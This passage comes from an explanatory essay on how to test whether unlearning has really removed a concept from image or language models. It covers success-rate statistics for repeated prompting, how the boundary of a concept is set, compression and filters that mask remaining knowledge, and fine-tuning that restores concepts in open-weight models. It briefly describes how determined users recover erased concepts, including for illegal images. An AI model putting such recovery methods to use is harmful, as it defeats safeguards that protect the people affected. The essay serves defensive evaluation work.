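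The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent. Suppose half of all prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 45 times has only about a 50% chance of success, because half the time the prompt can't work. Someone who already knows a good prompt needs just 22 tries for a 90% chance. The formula is correct only for someone who picks a new prompt at random for every try. A developer should therefore report how success rates vary between prompts as well as the average.

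A test in which every attempt to recover the concept fails also leaves room for doubt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a tester would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. So 300 failures can't comfortably rule out a 1% rate, and at that rate a user would have a 90% chance of recovering the concept at least once in 230 tries.

Creţu and colleagues think the measure can show that a defence is too weak, but not that it is strong enough. People who want illegal images may be willing to wait days, share computing costs and open several accounts.

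### What to include in a test

Before testing whether a model no longer contains a concept, such as the English springer spaniel, a developer should write down what the concept includes. This can be unclear. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which might cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the films based on them. A developer who decides this only after seeing the results can choose the boundary that makes the method look best.

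The test should then cover synonyms and subtypes inside that boundary, which edits often miss, and neighbours outside it, such as setters, which edits often damage.

Some of the test should use combinations and descriptions that nobody used to develop the method. The detector trained on harmful pairs did much worse on pairs it hadn't seen. The classifier that Thaker and colleagues examined had learned to recognise a phrase in the test's instructions instead of the subject of the questions. The new combinations and descriptions are also less likely to go out of date if the developer keeps them private and replaces them regularly.

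For facts, the tester should check whether the target can be deduced from other facts the model retains. Deep unlearning scores measure this using chains of facts. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) suggests a related test for models that make predictions from data. In its example, a model that diagnoses lung disease has learned to associate one hospital with high risk. After a developer removes the hospital's name, the model's predictions may still depend on the hospital through patients' postcodes or the settings of its X-ray scanner.

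In one experiment, researchers retrained a model of heart disease without information about smoking. Standard tools detected no remaining influence from smoking, but the researchers' test found a substantial effect through blood pressure and body mass index. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the removal. Blood pressure is a valid basis for predicting heart disease, and a doctor would not want the model to ignore it. The researchers' method needs at least a rough account of what causes what, which is easier to give for a table of medical data than for a language model.

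The developer should test the model in the form people will receive. Compression can undo unlearning, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers often compress large models before using them. The survey also reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others. If a service adds a filter, the developer should test the model with and without it, so that nobody mistakes the filter's success for removal.

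A test should use the same kind of access to the model that users will have, so it has to include image inputs if users can upload pictures, and further training if the weights are public. The tester should also record how much information about the removed concept the test itself supplied.

Finally, the test should show what the model can still do, including whether it can combine permitted concepts and answer questions that mention the removed subject in passing. Otherwise the developer can't tell a model that has lost one concept from one that has become worse at everything.

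### What companies and official bodies ask for

Official documents have begun to treat filtering training data as a safety measure. Creţu and colleagues cite two examples, a 2024 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But they found no agreed definition of data filtering in either public policy or research. Some people use the term for removing the unwanted material itself, and others for removing one part of an unwanted combination. A company could truthfully claim to have filtered its data in either case, but only removing a part addresses recomposition.

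The system cards that companies publish with their models report the results of attempts to misuse those models. *FUSE* criticises evaluations of this kind because they cover one company's models or one capability, or report separate measurements that can't be combined. Such results can show that a model refused the testers' requests, but they don't by themselves show whether it lacked the knowledge, which a claim of removal requires.

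A short standard statement would help outsiders compare claims of removal without having to work out what each company meant by "removal". It could state the concept and its boundary, the model version, the access the testers had, the number of attempts they made, and any loss of the model's other abilities.

### If no test can prove absence

A developer might object that no test can prove that an image model can't draw something, because a tester would have to try every prompt with every pattern of starting noise. Creţu and colleagues accept that this is impossible, and Mazhar and Galhotra say that passing every test doesn't prove that nothing leaks. On this view, developers should aim to make recovery take a lot of effort, much as a safe's manufacturer promises that it will resist a burglar for a certain time.

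This is a reasonable standard for a hosted service. If removal raises the number of tries needed from 10 to 2,000, the company has far more chances to notice what someone is doing and suspend the account.

Making a concept hard to restore is a weaker defence for open-weight models, because one person can restore it and share the resulting model, leaving others with almost no work to do. The developer has to consider how much effort the most determined person would make, not the average user. Difficulty of restoration is also a poor standard for private facts, since a single success may be enough to expose someone.

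Even where making a concept harder to recover is enough, the developer should claim only that. For example, the developer could report that "testers using typed prompts needed about 2,000 tries", which others can check and correct. Saying that "the model no longer contains this concept" is a much stronger claim, and it could lead to serious harm if someone relies on it when deciding whether to release the weights.
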